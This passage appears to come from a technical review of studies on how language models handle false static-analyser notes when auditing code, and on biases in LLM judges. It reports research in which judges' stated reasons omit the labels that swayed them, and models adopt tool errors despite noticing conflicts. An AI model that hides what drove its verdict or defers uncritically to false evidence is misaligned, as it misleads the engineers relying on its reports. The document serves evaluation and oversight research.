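In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao tested whether models notice when a tool's evidence is false. They used 916 pairs of C and C++ functions, each with a known vulnerable version and its repair. The model had to label each function vulnerable or safe. The study covers 16,572 audits by 11 model configurations from four Chinese companies.

Liu and Gao wrote their own static analyser so that they would know which notes were true. For every risky operation, such as reading from an array, it lists the conditions that the code guarantees at that point and the dangers that the function does not rule out. The model saw the same function under up to six conditions, which differed only in the notes. The main set had 187 pairs, or 374 functions:

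| Notes shown to the model | Functions |
|---|---|
| None | 374 |
| All the analyser's notes, all true | 374 |
| True notes about operations that the repair affected | 189 |
| True notes about other operations | 183 |
| False assurances that a missing check exists (vulnerable versions only) | 83 |
| False alarms that an existing check is missing (repaired versions only) | 97 |

The most informative comparison is between true and false notes about the same operations in the same function, because the notes differ only in whether they are true.

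Showing all of the true notes changed accuracy by only 0.02 in the two configurations tested (95% confidence interval about −0.03 to 0.07). A possible reason comes from an earlier trial in which deepseek-chat reasoned through short Python programs. All 337 of its checked claims about their structure were correct, so an analyser had nothing to correct. IBM's hints, by contrast, concerned errors that its judges tended to miss.

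False notes had very different effects depending on what they claimed. These are the first four configurations, each compared with true notes on the same functions:

| Model | Vulnerable functions caught: true notes → false assurances | Repaired functions cleared: true notes → false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 75% → 64% | 67% → 79% |
| deepseek-flash (reasoning) | 87% → 90% | 37% → 55% |
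| deepseek-v4-pro (reasoning) | 97% → 83% | 29% → 32% |
| qwen-plus | 88% → 87% | 31% → 39% |

With false assurances, deepseek-chat missed ten vulnerable functions that it had caught with true notes, and caught only one that it had missed with true notes. The drop for deepseek-v4-pro is based on 29 functions and could be due to chance. The other two models barely changed, probably because they label most functions vulnerable whatever the notes contain. Four of seven models that Liu and Gao tested later caught significantly fewer vulnerabilities with false assurances; the drops ranged from 13 to 19 points.

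False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the 11 configurations. For the first two models in the table, they significantly raised it.

These drops probably overstate the harm compared with showing no notes, because the false assurances replaced true concerns that could have pointed the model to the flaw. True notes about the relevant operations had raised deepseek-chat's detection rate by about 6 points over no notes, although that gain was not statistically significant. The detection rate with a false assurance may therefore have been only about 5 points lower than with no analyser.

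### Checking alarms and accepting assurances

The models' written answers suggest an explanation. When the tool falsely reported a missing check, a model typically went to the line in question, found the check and rejected the alarm. It more often repeated a false assurance as fact and moved on to other code. By an automatic count, deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the sets of false alarms but only 28% of the sets of false assurances. Qwen-plus was the exception among the first four configurations. It disputed false assurances slightly more often than false alarms, and false assurances did not mislead it on these functions.

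False assurances might also be harder to disprove, since a model can refute a false alarm by finding one check but has to establish that a check is absent to refute an assurance. To test this, Liu and Gao asked deepseek-chat to verify every claim in a separate call:

| Claim | Share the model called false |
|---|---|
| False assurances | 76% |
| True assurances | 2% |
| False alarms | 79% |
| True alarms | 45% |

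When asked, the model refuted false assurances almost as often as false alarms. The slightly greater difficulty of refuting false assurances still explains part of the gap, because a function often had several false claims. Among 57 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions, the model refuted every false assurance in 36 of the vulnerable functions and every false alarm in 48 of the repaired ones.

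The last row of the table gives some reason to doubt that models check alarms carefully. The model also rejected almost half of the true alarms. Its rejection rates for true and false claims differ by 74 points for assurances but only 34 for alarms. Some of its resistance to false alarms may therefore come from a tendency to reject alarms in general, which would be harmful when they are real.

Accuracy is a poor measure of deference for a model that already calls nearly everything vulnerable, because an alarm can't push it much further. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far false notes moved verdicts towards their own claim, compared with true notes:

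Δ(assurance) = P(safe | false assurances) − P(safe | true notes)

Δ(alarm) = P(vulnerable | false alarms) − P(vulnerable | true notes)

*A* = Δ(assurance) − Δ(alarm)

They defined this measure after seeing results from the first four configurations, but wrote down their hypothesis and analysis before running the seven new models. In this replication, false assurances moved verdicts towards "safe" by an average of 0.11, and false alarms moved them away from "vulnerable" by 0.06. The mean asymmetry, *A*, was 0.16 after rounding, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.24. It was positive for every model except kimi-k2.6, which called most functions vulnerable under every condition.

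A positive *A* does not prove that models trust assurances more than alarms, because any general shift towards "safe" would also make *A* positive. Both kinds of false note moved verdicts that way. For example, a model that catches one false alarm might then dismiss real concerns in the same list. The claim that models trust assurances more therefore depends heavily on the written answers, in which six of the seven new models disputed false alarms more often than false assurances.

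The experiment also cannot show how often real analysers give false assurances. The functions were short, the models received them in isolation, and most models ran without extended reasoning.

### A separate call to check the notes

Liu and Gao tried eight ways of presenting the notes. The best instruction at first was to rewrite each assurance as a claim for the model to verify. On the main set, this raised deepseek-chat's detection rate under false assurances from 64% to 82%. On 192 unseen pairs, the rate rose only from 38% to 45%, which could easily be chance. They had chosen this wording as the best of four on the same functions they used to measure it, which tends to exaggerate its advantage.

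Printing the cited line of code beside each note did not help either, even when the line contradicted the note. Removing all assurances was worse, because the share of vulnerabilities the model caught when the notes were true fell by 10 points.

A separate call worked better. In this version, a model first checks each note against the code, quotes the lines that decide the matter and marks the note as confirmed, refuted or unclear. The auditing model then receives the remaining notes together with a list of those that the code contradicts. Liu and Gao settled on this method using one set of pairs, fixed their hypotheses, and ran it once on 300 others. These are the detection rates under false assurances:

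| Model | Notes as usual | Notes checked separately | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 54% | 66% | 0.002 |
| qwen-plus | 78% | 84% | 0.13 |

The 12-point gain for deepseek-chat came with no drop in its detection rate when the notes were true. Qwen-plus gained half as much, and its detection rate with true notes fell by 5 points, but neither change was significant.

On these 300 pairs, deepseek-chat scored only about 6 points lower with false assurances than with true notes, so the separate check gained more than the false assurances had taken away. A refuted assurance is probably useful evidence in itself, because it shows exactly which check is missing. Results from the development set support this, since listing the refuted notes raised detection by 13 points, while silently removing them raised it by 6. The benefit should be smaller with an analyser whose assurances are nearly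 always true, but the extra call costs the same.

### Deference to other tools

Models also accept wrong results from tools unrelated to security. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) altered the output of three tools and counted how often 14 models put the false content in their answers. When the errors were plausible, the models repeated them in 68% of cases for web searches, 40% for summaries by another model and 36% for calculations. Even on calculations they could do correctly without a tool, they adopted the wrong result 34% of the time.

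Models often noticed the conflict and still adopted the wrong result. When two Qwen models gave a wrong result from the calculation tool as their answer, their reasoning had mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of cases. Like Liu and Gao's prompts, an instruction to verify conflicting results helped only partly. It lowered the adoption of wrong calculations from 40% to 30% in six models, and of wrong search results from 75% to 70%.

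The way a result reaches the model may matter more. The same six models adopted a wrong calculation 40% of the time when it came from a tool they had called, but 2% of the time when the user supplied it in the prompt. The two situations differ in other ways, such as whether the model can run the tool again. Still, Liu and Gao put their notes in the prompt, so an agent that runs an analyser itself might rely on its output more than their models did.

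It is unclear whether stronger models adopt fewer of a tool's errors. Yang and colleagues found that larger models generally did, though not with every tool. But in *When the Tool Decides* (2026), where the tool was a neural network trained on linked data, agents adopted its output wholesale, and stronger models did so more completely.

### Smart contracts and Slither's report

Susan, Arusoaie and Lucanu (2026) found in *Benchmarking LLM-Based Static Analysis for Secure Smart Contract Development* that models largely repeated an analyser's alarms, which seems to conflict with Liu and Gao's results. Smart contracts are programs that run on a blockchain and generally cannot be changed once deployed. The researchers tested fifteen models, three of them in two versions, on 88 contracts with a known flaw and 88 nearly identical ones without it. The models looked for flaws with and without a report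 from Slither, a static analyser for smart contracts.

One model's findings matched Slither's 354% more often when it had Slither's report. Another model's matches rose by 276%, even though it was instructed to reason step by step and try to disprove Slither's findings. Susan and colleagues call this the "stochastic mirror" effect. They suggest that the models often used the extra reasoning to justify those findings instead of testing them.

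The published counts give these averages over all 18 versions:

| Prompt | Flaws detected | Sound contracts flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 31% | 23% | 0.54 |
| Basic, with Slither's report | 38% | 24% | 0.57 |
| Step by step | 23% | 16% | 0.53 |
| Step by step, with Slither's report | 29% | 14% | 0.58 |

Balanced accuracy rose by only 0.03 and 0.04, from a level close to the 0.50 of random guessing. But the report increased the share of flaws found by about 7 points with little change in false alarms, so some of the repetition was useful. A model that carefully confirmed Slither's correct findings would also match it more often. Measuring uncritical copying would require counting matches with Slither's true and false findings separately.

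The false-alarm rates also leave out many possible errors, because Susan and colleagues scored each contract only for the flaw its pair was designed to test. If a model copied a false finding about something else, its score stayed the same. The tables also don't include results for Slither alone, so they can't show whether a model with Slither's report does better than Slither itself.

The prompts may explain some of the difference from Liu and Gao's results. The basic prompt told the models to ground their analysis in Slither's output, while Liu and Gao presented their notes as reference material. Susan and colleagues propose giving models facts about a program's structure, such as the order in which its parts can run, instead of a list of suspected flaws.

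### When models dismiss real alarms

Static analysers raise so many false alarms that companies often want a model to discard them. Scepticism helps with this but is dangerous when an alarm is real. Xiong and Zhang tested this trade-off on a sample of alarms from real Java projects. With GPT-5, an agent called OpenHands recognised 28 of 30 false alarms, but the published percentages imply that it also dismissed 12 of 18 real vulnerabilities. With DeepSeek Chat, the same agent kept all 19 real vulnerabilities in its sample but recognised only 12 of 31 false alarms.

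Better access to the code can improve this trade-off. In a test on 50 alarms from C and C++ projects, Xiong and Zhang used Claude Sonnet 4 in an agent that could search the whole project. The agent recognised 21 of the 22 false alarms and dismissed one of the 28 real problems. The same model with a single prompt recognised eight of the false alarms.

Dismissing an alarm means claiming that the error cannot occur in any possible run of the program, because a single run with the error makes the alarm real. A convincing explanation from a model cannot establish that claim.

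*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an Android audio driver. The driver accepts a number from the user, checks that it is at most 16, and uses it to limit how many items of a 16-item array it fills. The check is inadequate, though it looks sufficient, because the driver then stores the 64-bit number in 32 bits. Some large negative numbers pass the check and become positive numbers above 16 when stored, so the driver writes past the end of the array. An earlier system based on a language model had dismissed the alarm about this bug, as had human reviewers.

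### EVIDENT: the model prepares, the analyser decides

Li and colleagues' system, EVIDENT, takes its verdict from Frama-C/Eva, a static analyser that works out every value a variable could have at each point in the program. Eva is precise enough to find the audio bug, but running it at that precision on the whole Linux kernel is impractical. EVIDENT therefore has a language model write a harness, a small C program that sets up the conditions needed to analyse one suspicious piece of code.

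The model could make the same mistake in the harness that it would have made in a verdict. If it assumed that users only enter numbers from 0 to 16, Eva would correctly find no error in the harness, but the bug would remain in the driver. EVIDENT limits this risk by requiring every numeric input to cover its type's full range. It then checks three things:

- The harness has not narrowed an input before calling the driver.
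- Eva reaches the operation that raised the alarm.
- The harness does not skip a step on the reported path to that operation.

If a check fails, the model can try to repair the harness. EVIDENT discards an alarm only if the harness passes all three checks and Eva rules out the reported error. Otherwise, the alarm stays on the engineer's list, including when the analysis runs out of time.

The test used 200 alarms from Android kernel drivers, 40 of which were confirmed bugs. The table compares EVIDENT with two systems that leave the verdict to the model, BugLens and OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and with three altered versions of EVIDENT. All used GPT-5.5:

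| System | False alarms discarded (of 160) | Real bugs discarded (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| BugLens | 127 | 14 |
| Codex | 124 | 18 |
| Codex, told to avoid discarding bugs | 123 | 11 |
| EVIDENT | 102 | 0 |
| EVIDENT, model chooses the input values, no checks | 116 | 9 |
| EVIDENT, full input ranges but no checks | 99 | 1 |
| EVIDENT, model gives the final verdict | 98 | 4 |

With three other models, EVIDENT discarded between 78 and 98 of the false alarms and again no real bugs, while BugLens discarded between 4 and 17 real bugs. With GPT-5.5, BugLens had a higher overall accuracy than EVIDENT (76.5% compared with 71.0%) because accuracy counts discarding a real bug and keeping a false alarm as equally bad.

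Most of EVIDENT's protection came from the rule about input ranges, which reduced lost bugs from nine to one. The three checks saved the last one. In the final version in the table, GPT-5.5 overruled correct results from Eva and discarded four real bugs. In three of those cases, it reasoned incorrectly about how C handles integers. Liu and Gao's models had made the opposite mistake of trusting false evidence too much.

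EVIDENT still left engineers with 98 of the 200 alarms to examine, 58 of them false. Often Eva wasn't precise enough to rule out the reported error, or the harness used a simplified stand-in for a function that would have prevented the error. Building a harness cost about $0.50 per alarm, and the whole process took about ten minutes.

Although none of the 40 bugs were lost, the true loss rate could be as high as about 7%. All but one of the bugs came from the same detector. The four models worked on the same 40 bugs, so their results are not independent. The three checks do not prove that a harness preserves every way of triggering a bug. Li and colleagues developed them on the same 200 alarms, using harnesses from a different model, and new code may lead to harness errors that the checks do not catch.

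## Bias and inconsistency across many judges

False notes from an analyser can mislead a judge about what the code does. A judge can also be swayed by things unrelated to the quality of the work, such as which of two answers comes first, how long an answer is, or who supposedly wrote it. These can affect the judge the same way on every run, so running it again doesn't reveal the bias.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 language models from nine companies as judges and collected about 541,000 judgments in March and April 2026. The judges chose the better of two answers in three test sets:

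- MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons of chatbot answers, with human experts' preferences. The experts could also call a tie.
- JudgeBench has 350 pairs on subjects such as mathematics and coding, with labels based on which answer is objectively correct.
- RewardBench has 2,981 pairs, each with one good answer and one that its makers rejected.

Norman and colleagues measured the judges' repeatability, biases and agreement with these labels. They gave all the judges the same prompt and switched off or limited the extra reasoning that newer models can do before answering, so those models might do better in normal use.

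### Agreement depends on the test

On MT-Bench, the judges matched the experts 79% to 85% of the time, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. Chance agreement, which kappa removes, explains only a small part of this gap, although Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to it. With three possible verdicts and chance agreement of about a third, 85% agreement would give a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33), or about 0.78.

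Most of the gap probably comes from ties. The percentages leave out every pair that the experts called a tie, while kappa apparently includes them. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) used 400 MT-Bench pairs, 24% of which people had called ties. Four of its five judges called a tie only 3% or 4% of the time. If a judge never calls a tie and agrees with people on 85% of the pairs they didn't call ties, it agrees with them on 0.85 × 0.76, or 65%, of all pairs. Chance agreement would be about 38%, so kappa is (0.65 − 0.38)/(1 − 0.38), or about 0.43, which is within the audit's range.

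The choice of test also changes which judge looks best. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. The 21 judges' kappas were similar on MT-Bench but ranged from 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench. JudgeBench is the better guide for technical work because its labels record correctness rather than human preference.

### Swapping the order

Suppose an engineer asks a judge to choose between two versions of the medical laboratory's class diagram. Version P allows several tests per requisition, as the description requires, and version Q allows only one. The judge chooses P when P comes first and Q when Q comes first, so neither verdict is evidence about which multiplicity is correct. If the engineer repeats each order five times and gets the same answers, the judge is perfectly repeatable but still right only when P comes first.

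Now suppose the engineer does this with 100 pairs of diagrams. The judge prefers the same diagram in both orders for 70 pairs, picks whichever comes first for 24, and picks whichever comes second for 6. Two measures describe the result:

- The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes with the order, here 30%.
- Position bias is how far the share of verdicts for the first position is from one half. The judge picked the first position in 70 + 48 = 118 of its 200 verdicts, or 59%, so its position bias is 0.09.

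If the 30 flips had been split evenly, the position bias would be zero, even though the order would still have decided 30% of the pairs. The flip rate is therefore more informative than the position bias for anyone relying on single verdicts.

These are results for six of the audited judges. Repeatability is Krippendorff's alpha between repeated runs on MT-Bench, where 1 means identical verdicts:

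| Judge | Repeatability | Position bias, MT-Bench | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench | Kappa, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.96 | 0.004 | 4% | 2% | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.98 | 0.038 | 4% | 2% | 0.84 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.89 | 0.020 | 18% | 16% | 0.72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.99 | 0.125 | 12% | 22% | 0.58 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.95 | 0.057 | 8% | 25% | 0.28 |
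| Qwen 3 8B | 0.99 | 0.192 | 19% | 37% | 0.29 |

Position bias was below 0.06 for 17 of the 21 judges, but low bias doesn't guarantee consistent verdicts. Minimax M2.7 had little overall preference for either position, yet it changed its verdict on 18% of the pairs. Some of those changes were probably random, because it was also the least repeatable judge.

The published position biases may be too high. When every verdict names a winner, position bias can't exceed half the flip rate, but the biases published for Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash almost equal their full flip rates. Either ties affected the calculation or the researchers used a different formula from the one they describe.

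The order of the answers affected verdicts more on JudgeBench, the harder test. Among the 17 judges that took both tests, the average flip rate rose from 10% on MT-Bench to 17% on JudgeBench. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 13% to 38%, while the rates for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell slightly.

A test that doesn't control for the order of answers can reward a bias toward the first one. The standard program for loading RewardBench puts the better answer first in every pair, so a judge that always chose the first answer would score 100%. Norman and colleagues prevented this by shuffling the answers within each pair. People can show the same bias. Soumik excluded one human annotator who chose the first response in all 30 comparisons.

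### Repeatable and wrong

Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge in the audit, but it also had the highest position bias and one of the lowest kappas on JudgeBench. Norman and colleagues call this combination the "consistency–bias paradox". It can happen because repeatability compares a judge with itself, so an error the judge makes every time counts as agreement. GPT-5.2 likewise repeated most of its wrongful rejections of Lean statements.

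High repeatability also depends partly on the temperature setting, because lowering the temperature makes a judge's verdicts more repeatable without making them more accurate. The audit ran at temperature 0, where a model chooses the most likely next word instead of sampling among several. Norman and colleagues cite earlier research in which judges repeated more than 95% of their verdicts at temperature 0 but as few as 70% at temperature 1.

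They recommend four steps to anyone deploying a judge: report a chance-corrected measure of agreement, swap the order of the answers, repeat the test at least three times, and use at least two test sets, one based on preferences and one on correctness. If repeatability exceeds 0.95, they advise checking that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable. That limit is lenient, since Llama 3.3 70B meets it comfortably yet changed its verdict on a quarter of the JudgeBench pairs when the order of the answers changed.

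### Length and formatting

Verbosity bias is a preference for longer answers that are no better. Norman and colleagues measured it on ordinary MT-Bench pairs as the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict. The correlation was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, which would make the bias negligible.

Soumik tested it by padding. A model expanded 50 short answers from an average of 64 words to 178 without adding new facts, and a fair judge should have called each pair a tie. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one. Soumik measured formatting preferences in the same way, with identical content in plain prose and in markdown, which adds headings, bullet points and bold type. All five of Soumik's judges were also in the audit:

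| Judge | Length, audit | Length, padded answers | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.001 | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.003 | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.001 | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | 0.003 | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.004 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

In *MM-JudgeBias*, Lee, Park and Im (2026) also found a strong effect of length, this time in judges that read images. Five judges chose between an answer and a wordier version with the same meaning. The extra length swayed them more than a change of order did.

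The design of the tests explains the conflict with the audit better than images do. Soumik found large length preferences using text alone and some of the same models, so images are unlikely to be the cause. Two ordinary answers differ in correctness, clarity and much else, so a preference for length may decide only the close cases. When one answer is a padded copy of the other, they differ in little besides length. The padded test therefore shows that the preference exists, while a test on ordinary pairs should show how much it matters in practice.

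However, the audit's correlations are suspiciously small. Even if length had no effect on the verdicts, random variation across 2,391 pairs would typically produce a correlation of 0.01 or 0.02 in either direction, but 17 of the 21 judges were below 0.005. An accurate judge should also show a positive correlation if better answers tend to be longer. The calculation may have combined both orders of each pair and reversed the verdicts but not the length differences, which would cancel out almost any effect. I would not rely on the audit as evidence that verbosity bias has gone away.

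The padded test also has a weakness, because a reader might prefer a 178-word explanation to a 64-word one even if the longer one adds no facts. Soumik also tested 25 pairs in which the shorter answer was a cut-off version of the longer one. All five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time, so they can recognise when length is useful.

The preference for markdown was the largest bias in Soumik's study, and it was especially strong for technical material. On coding questions, the bias was +0.90 for Claude Sonnet 4 and +0.85 for both Gemini models, although GPT-4o slightly preferred prose. To check whether markdown is simply easier to read, two people compared 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The sample was small, and one of the two people was Soumik.

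### Missing and mismatched pictures

Most of Lee and colleagues' benchmark tests something more basic, which is whether a judge uses the picture at all. The judge receives a question about an image and a response to it, and scores the response from 1 to 10. The researchers then replace the image with a black rectangle. The judge can no longer check the response, so its score should fall. They measure the drop as a share of the largest possible one:

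(*y* − *ŷ*) / (*y* − 1)

where *y* is the original score and *ŷ* is the new one. A fall from 9 to 7 gives 2/8, or 0.25, and a rise counts as zero.

With the black rectangle, the models tested averaged 0.29. Gemini 3 Pro did best at 0.91, while GPT-5.1 scored 0.19 even with its reasoning set to high. The average was 0.52 when the researchers substituted an unrelated image and 0.98 when they substituted an unrelated question, so the judges noticed mismatched text far more reliably than mismatched images.

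A judge might give a high score because it had no way to refuse, so Lee and colleagues repeated the test with three judges that could answer "N/A". The judges did so for 7% to 26% of the samples, and leaving those samples out did not improve the overall scores. This is a serious problem for reviewing drawings of circuits or software, because a judge may approve a drawing it has never seen if the file fails to load. In the PDF tests, Claude 3.5 similarly assessed image descriptions that it had invented.

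### Preference for its own work

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own output over equally good work by others. A judge that scores its own work higher doesn't necessarily have this bias, because its work may be better. Lee and colleagues report that judges of image answers tended to favour their own, but they compared average scores for responses from three models, which doesn't by itself rule out differences in quality.

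Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tried to separate the two. They asked each of ten models 30 times to pick 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200. The models wrote no text, so a judge could not recognise its own writing style. Each model still made characteristic choices, and a simple program could identify which model had made a selection about half the time, compared with 10% by chance.

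All ten models then scored all 300 selections on a seven-point scale without being told which model had made each one. Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points higher than the others, and GPT-5.5 scored its own 0.86 higher. Two models scored their own lower, including Grok 4.3, by 0.67 points. But nearly every judge gave high scores to Kimi's selections, so the researchers fitted a statistical model that allowed for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge. They also left out two judges that gave almost everything the same score. With these changes, the average self-preference was 0.003 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.06.

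The average effect can be zero even if some judges favour their own work and others mark it down. When the analysis included all ten judges, the average effect was again not significant, but the effect varied considerably from judge to judge. The result may also not apply to code or prose, where a judge can recognise its own style.

### Authorship labels

Chae and colleagues then told the judges who had made each selection, sometimes falsely. They used pairs of selections that the judge had earlier scored almost equally, one its own and one not, and showed each selection under both labels, "your own selection" and "another language model".

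Judges scored the same selection 0.43 points higher when it was labelled as their own, and its true source made no measurable difference. All ten judges favoured the "own" label, but in different ways. Compared with their scores without labels, six judges raised scores for work labelled as their own and lowered the rest. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for work labelled as their own, and GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for work labelled as coming from "another language model".

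The effect was smaller but still present for 90 research proposals. The "own" label raised the overall score by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but lowered the feasibility score by 0.1. Nobody has shown how large the effect is when there is a correct answer, as there is for most design flaws. But the effect is easy to remove. A program can delete author names and comments such as "generated by" before the judge sees a file, and the prompt for a model that revises its own work can leave out who wrote it.

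### Cues that judges don't mention

A reader might hope to catch these influences in the judge's explanation. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested this with six older models. The judges compared 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of stories, and gave a brief reason for each choice. The researchers added made-up labels, such as one saying that the first answer dated from 2025 and the second from 1950, and then swapped them. They measured how much the labels shifted the judge's choices, in percentage points, and how often its reasons mentioned them:

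| Judge | Label | Material | Shift | Reasons mentioning it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Written in 2025 or 1950 | Factual answers | 30 | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Written in 2025 or 1950 | Stories | 71 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Human or language model | Stories | 45 | 1.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | Educated or uneducated author | Stories | 74 | 13% |
| Qwen3 235B | Written in 2025 or 1950 | Factual answers | 32 | 57% |
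| Qwen3 235B | Black or white author | Factual answers | −3 | 46% |

The date shifted GPT-4o's choices by 30 points, but its explanations never mentioned it. On factual questions, almost half of Qwen3's reasons mentioned the author's ethnicity, although it hardly affected the choices. A judge's explanation is therefore poor evidence of what influenced its choice.

The zeros are the strongest results. The low percentages are harder to interpret, because a judge has no reason to mention a label that didn't affect its verdict. The judges also had to give their choice before their reason, so the reason could not have influenced the choice. A model that reasons before deciding might disclose more. A date can be relevant to a factual answer, because science has changed since 1950, but it is harder to defend as a reason for preferring a story.

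Swapping the labels showed that they influenced the judgments, although the explanations didn't mention them. An engineer can run the same test on any other cue that might matter, such as the name of the person who submitted a design.

### Which remedies worked

Soumik compared nine ways of running a judge. The main ones were swapping the order and calling a tie if the two verdicts differed, asking for step-by-step analysis before the verdict, giving the judge a scored rubric, and a combination of all three. The tests date from April to June 2025, so the models are now old. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that agreed with the human labels. LLMBar contains pairs in which one answer is clearly better but the other has superficial appeal:

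| Judge | MT-Bench: basic | Swap | Step by step | Combined | LLMBar: basic | Swap | Step by step | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.7 | 66.2 | 65.5 | 83.5 | 76.0 | 83.5 | 76.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 58.8 | 65.2 | 69.5 | 74.0 | 70.0 | 87.0 | 78.0 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 66.5 | 65.4 | 65.7 | 73.4 | 62.3 | 76.4 | 65.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 | 68.0 | 66.0 | 69.5 | 66.5 | 60.0 | 70.5 | 53.5 |
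| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 68.2 | 65.5 | 71.0 | 80.0 | 78.5 | 83.0 | 81.0 |

On MT-Bench, the combination helped three judges, and the gains for Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On LLMBar, swapping lowered every judge's score. Step-by-step analysis was the safest choice because it never lowered a score on either test, and it raised Claude Sonnet 4's LLMBar score by 13 points. A rubric alone made little difference on MT-Bench and lowered Llama's LLMBar score by 8 points.

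The opposite effects of swapping probably come from the ties. People called 24% of the MT-Bench pairs ties, so a judge that turns its contradictions into ties will often be right. LLMBar has no ties, so every contradiction counts as an error, even if the first verdict was correct. Two versions of a schematic, one with a wiring error, are more like an LLMBar pair. The engineer should still swap their order, but should treat contradictory verdicts as undecided and look at the schematics instead of recording a tie.

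Swapping the order of the answers was useful even though Soumik reports a position bias of at most 0.04 for all five judges. That figure comes from pairs of identical answers, which are easy to judge as ties. On the real MT-Bench pairs, swapping raised GPT-4o's share of ties from 4% to 21%, so its verdict must have changed with the order on at least about 17% of those pairs.

No remedy reduced the preference for length in all the judges. The combined method, which raised agreement the most, increased that preference in four of the five judges. It rose from −0.04 to +0.28 in GPT-4o and from −0.12 to +0.14 in Claude Sonnet 4. Step-by-step analysis weakened the preference for markdown, from 0.76 to 0.60 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 in Claude Sonnet 4. Converting both answers to the same format before judging, which Soumik also recommends, should remove that preference entirely.

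Lee and colleagues prompted image judges to inspect the question, the picture and the response separately before giving a score. The overall reliability score rose from 0.66 to 0.73 for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 0.61 to 0.65 for GPT-5 mini, but barely changed for a third judge. Adding judges is another common remedy, but it does little to reduce a bias they share.

### Departing from the rubric

A rubric is supposed to limit these influences by listing the criteria the judge should use. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) examined whether judges' overall verdicts follow from their own rubric scores, using Arena-Hard Auto, a set of 500 difficult questions for chatbots. Each judge compared two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict.

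Suppose a judge rates answer A better on correctness and completeness and calls the other three criteria equal, but its overall verdict favours B. No sensible weighting of the five criteria gives that result, so something outside the rubric must have decided it. To measure how often verdicts and criteria come apart, Feuer and colleagues fitted an equation that predicts the overall score *o* from the five criterion scores:

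*o* = β₀ + β₁*f*₁ + β₂*f*₂ + … + β₅*f*₅ + ε

The weights β are whatever fits the judge's verdicts best, and ε is the part that the criteria can't explain. They also tried a more flexible equation with squares and products of the scores. The share of variation in the verdicts that remained unexplained was:

| Judge | Unexplained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 52% |
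| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60–61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87–91% |

Failure to follow instructions accounts for only part of the unexplained variation. The prompt told judges to decide how much each criterion mattered for each question, but the equation uses the same weights for every question, so it would leave some variation unexplained even for a judge that followed the prompt perfectly. The researchers' program also recorded a tie whenever it could not find a verdict in a judge's reply. This happened in about 13% to 17% of cases for DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning in the two main settings, but almost never for GPT-4o-mini.

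Scores on the five criteria were also hard to tell apart. The rank correlation between most pairs was above 0.93, as if the judges had scored each answer on one general impression. Some of this correlation may reflect real differences in quality, because the answers came from models ranging from the tiny OPT-125M to GPT-4, and a much better model is usually better at most things. The rubric also linked two of the criteria, with a note that short answers typically score higher on both correctness and conciseness.

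After the benchmark combined the verdicts into a ranking of models, the five criteria explained 99.8% of the variation. Feuer and colleagues argue that the ranking method hides the judges' inconsistency. Averaging over hundreds of questions also removes random errors, which is legitimate for comparing models but doesn't help an engineer who needs a verdict on one schematic.

A designer can stop a judge from overruling its own criteria by having a program calculate the verdict. In Gerek and colleagues' system for scoring patches, the judge only marks whether each criterion is met, and a program does the rest. These marks can still reflect a general impression, and asking about each criterion separately is one way to reduce that. When Feuer and colleagues tried this, the scores changed considerably, but the ranking of the models stayed largely the same.

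### From choosing answers to listing defects

Most of these measurements come from judges choosing between two answers, and most of the rest from judges giving an overall score. Engineers usually want a list of defects in a single artefact, and few studies have measured the same biases in judges that produce such lists. The main exception is repeatability, which was measured, for example, in the repeated scans of the Pillow library.

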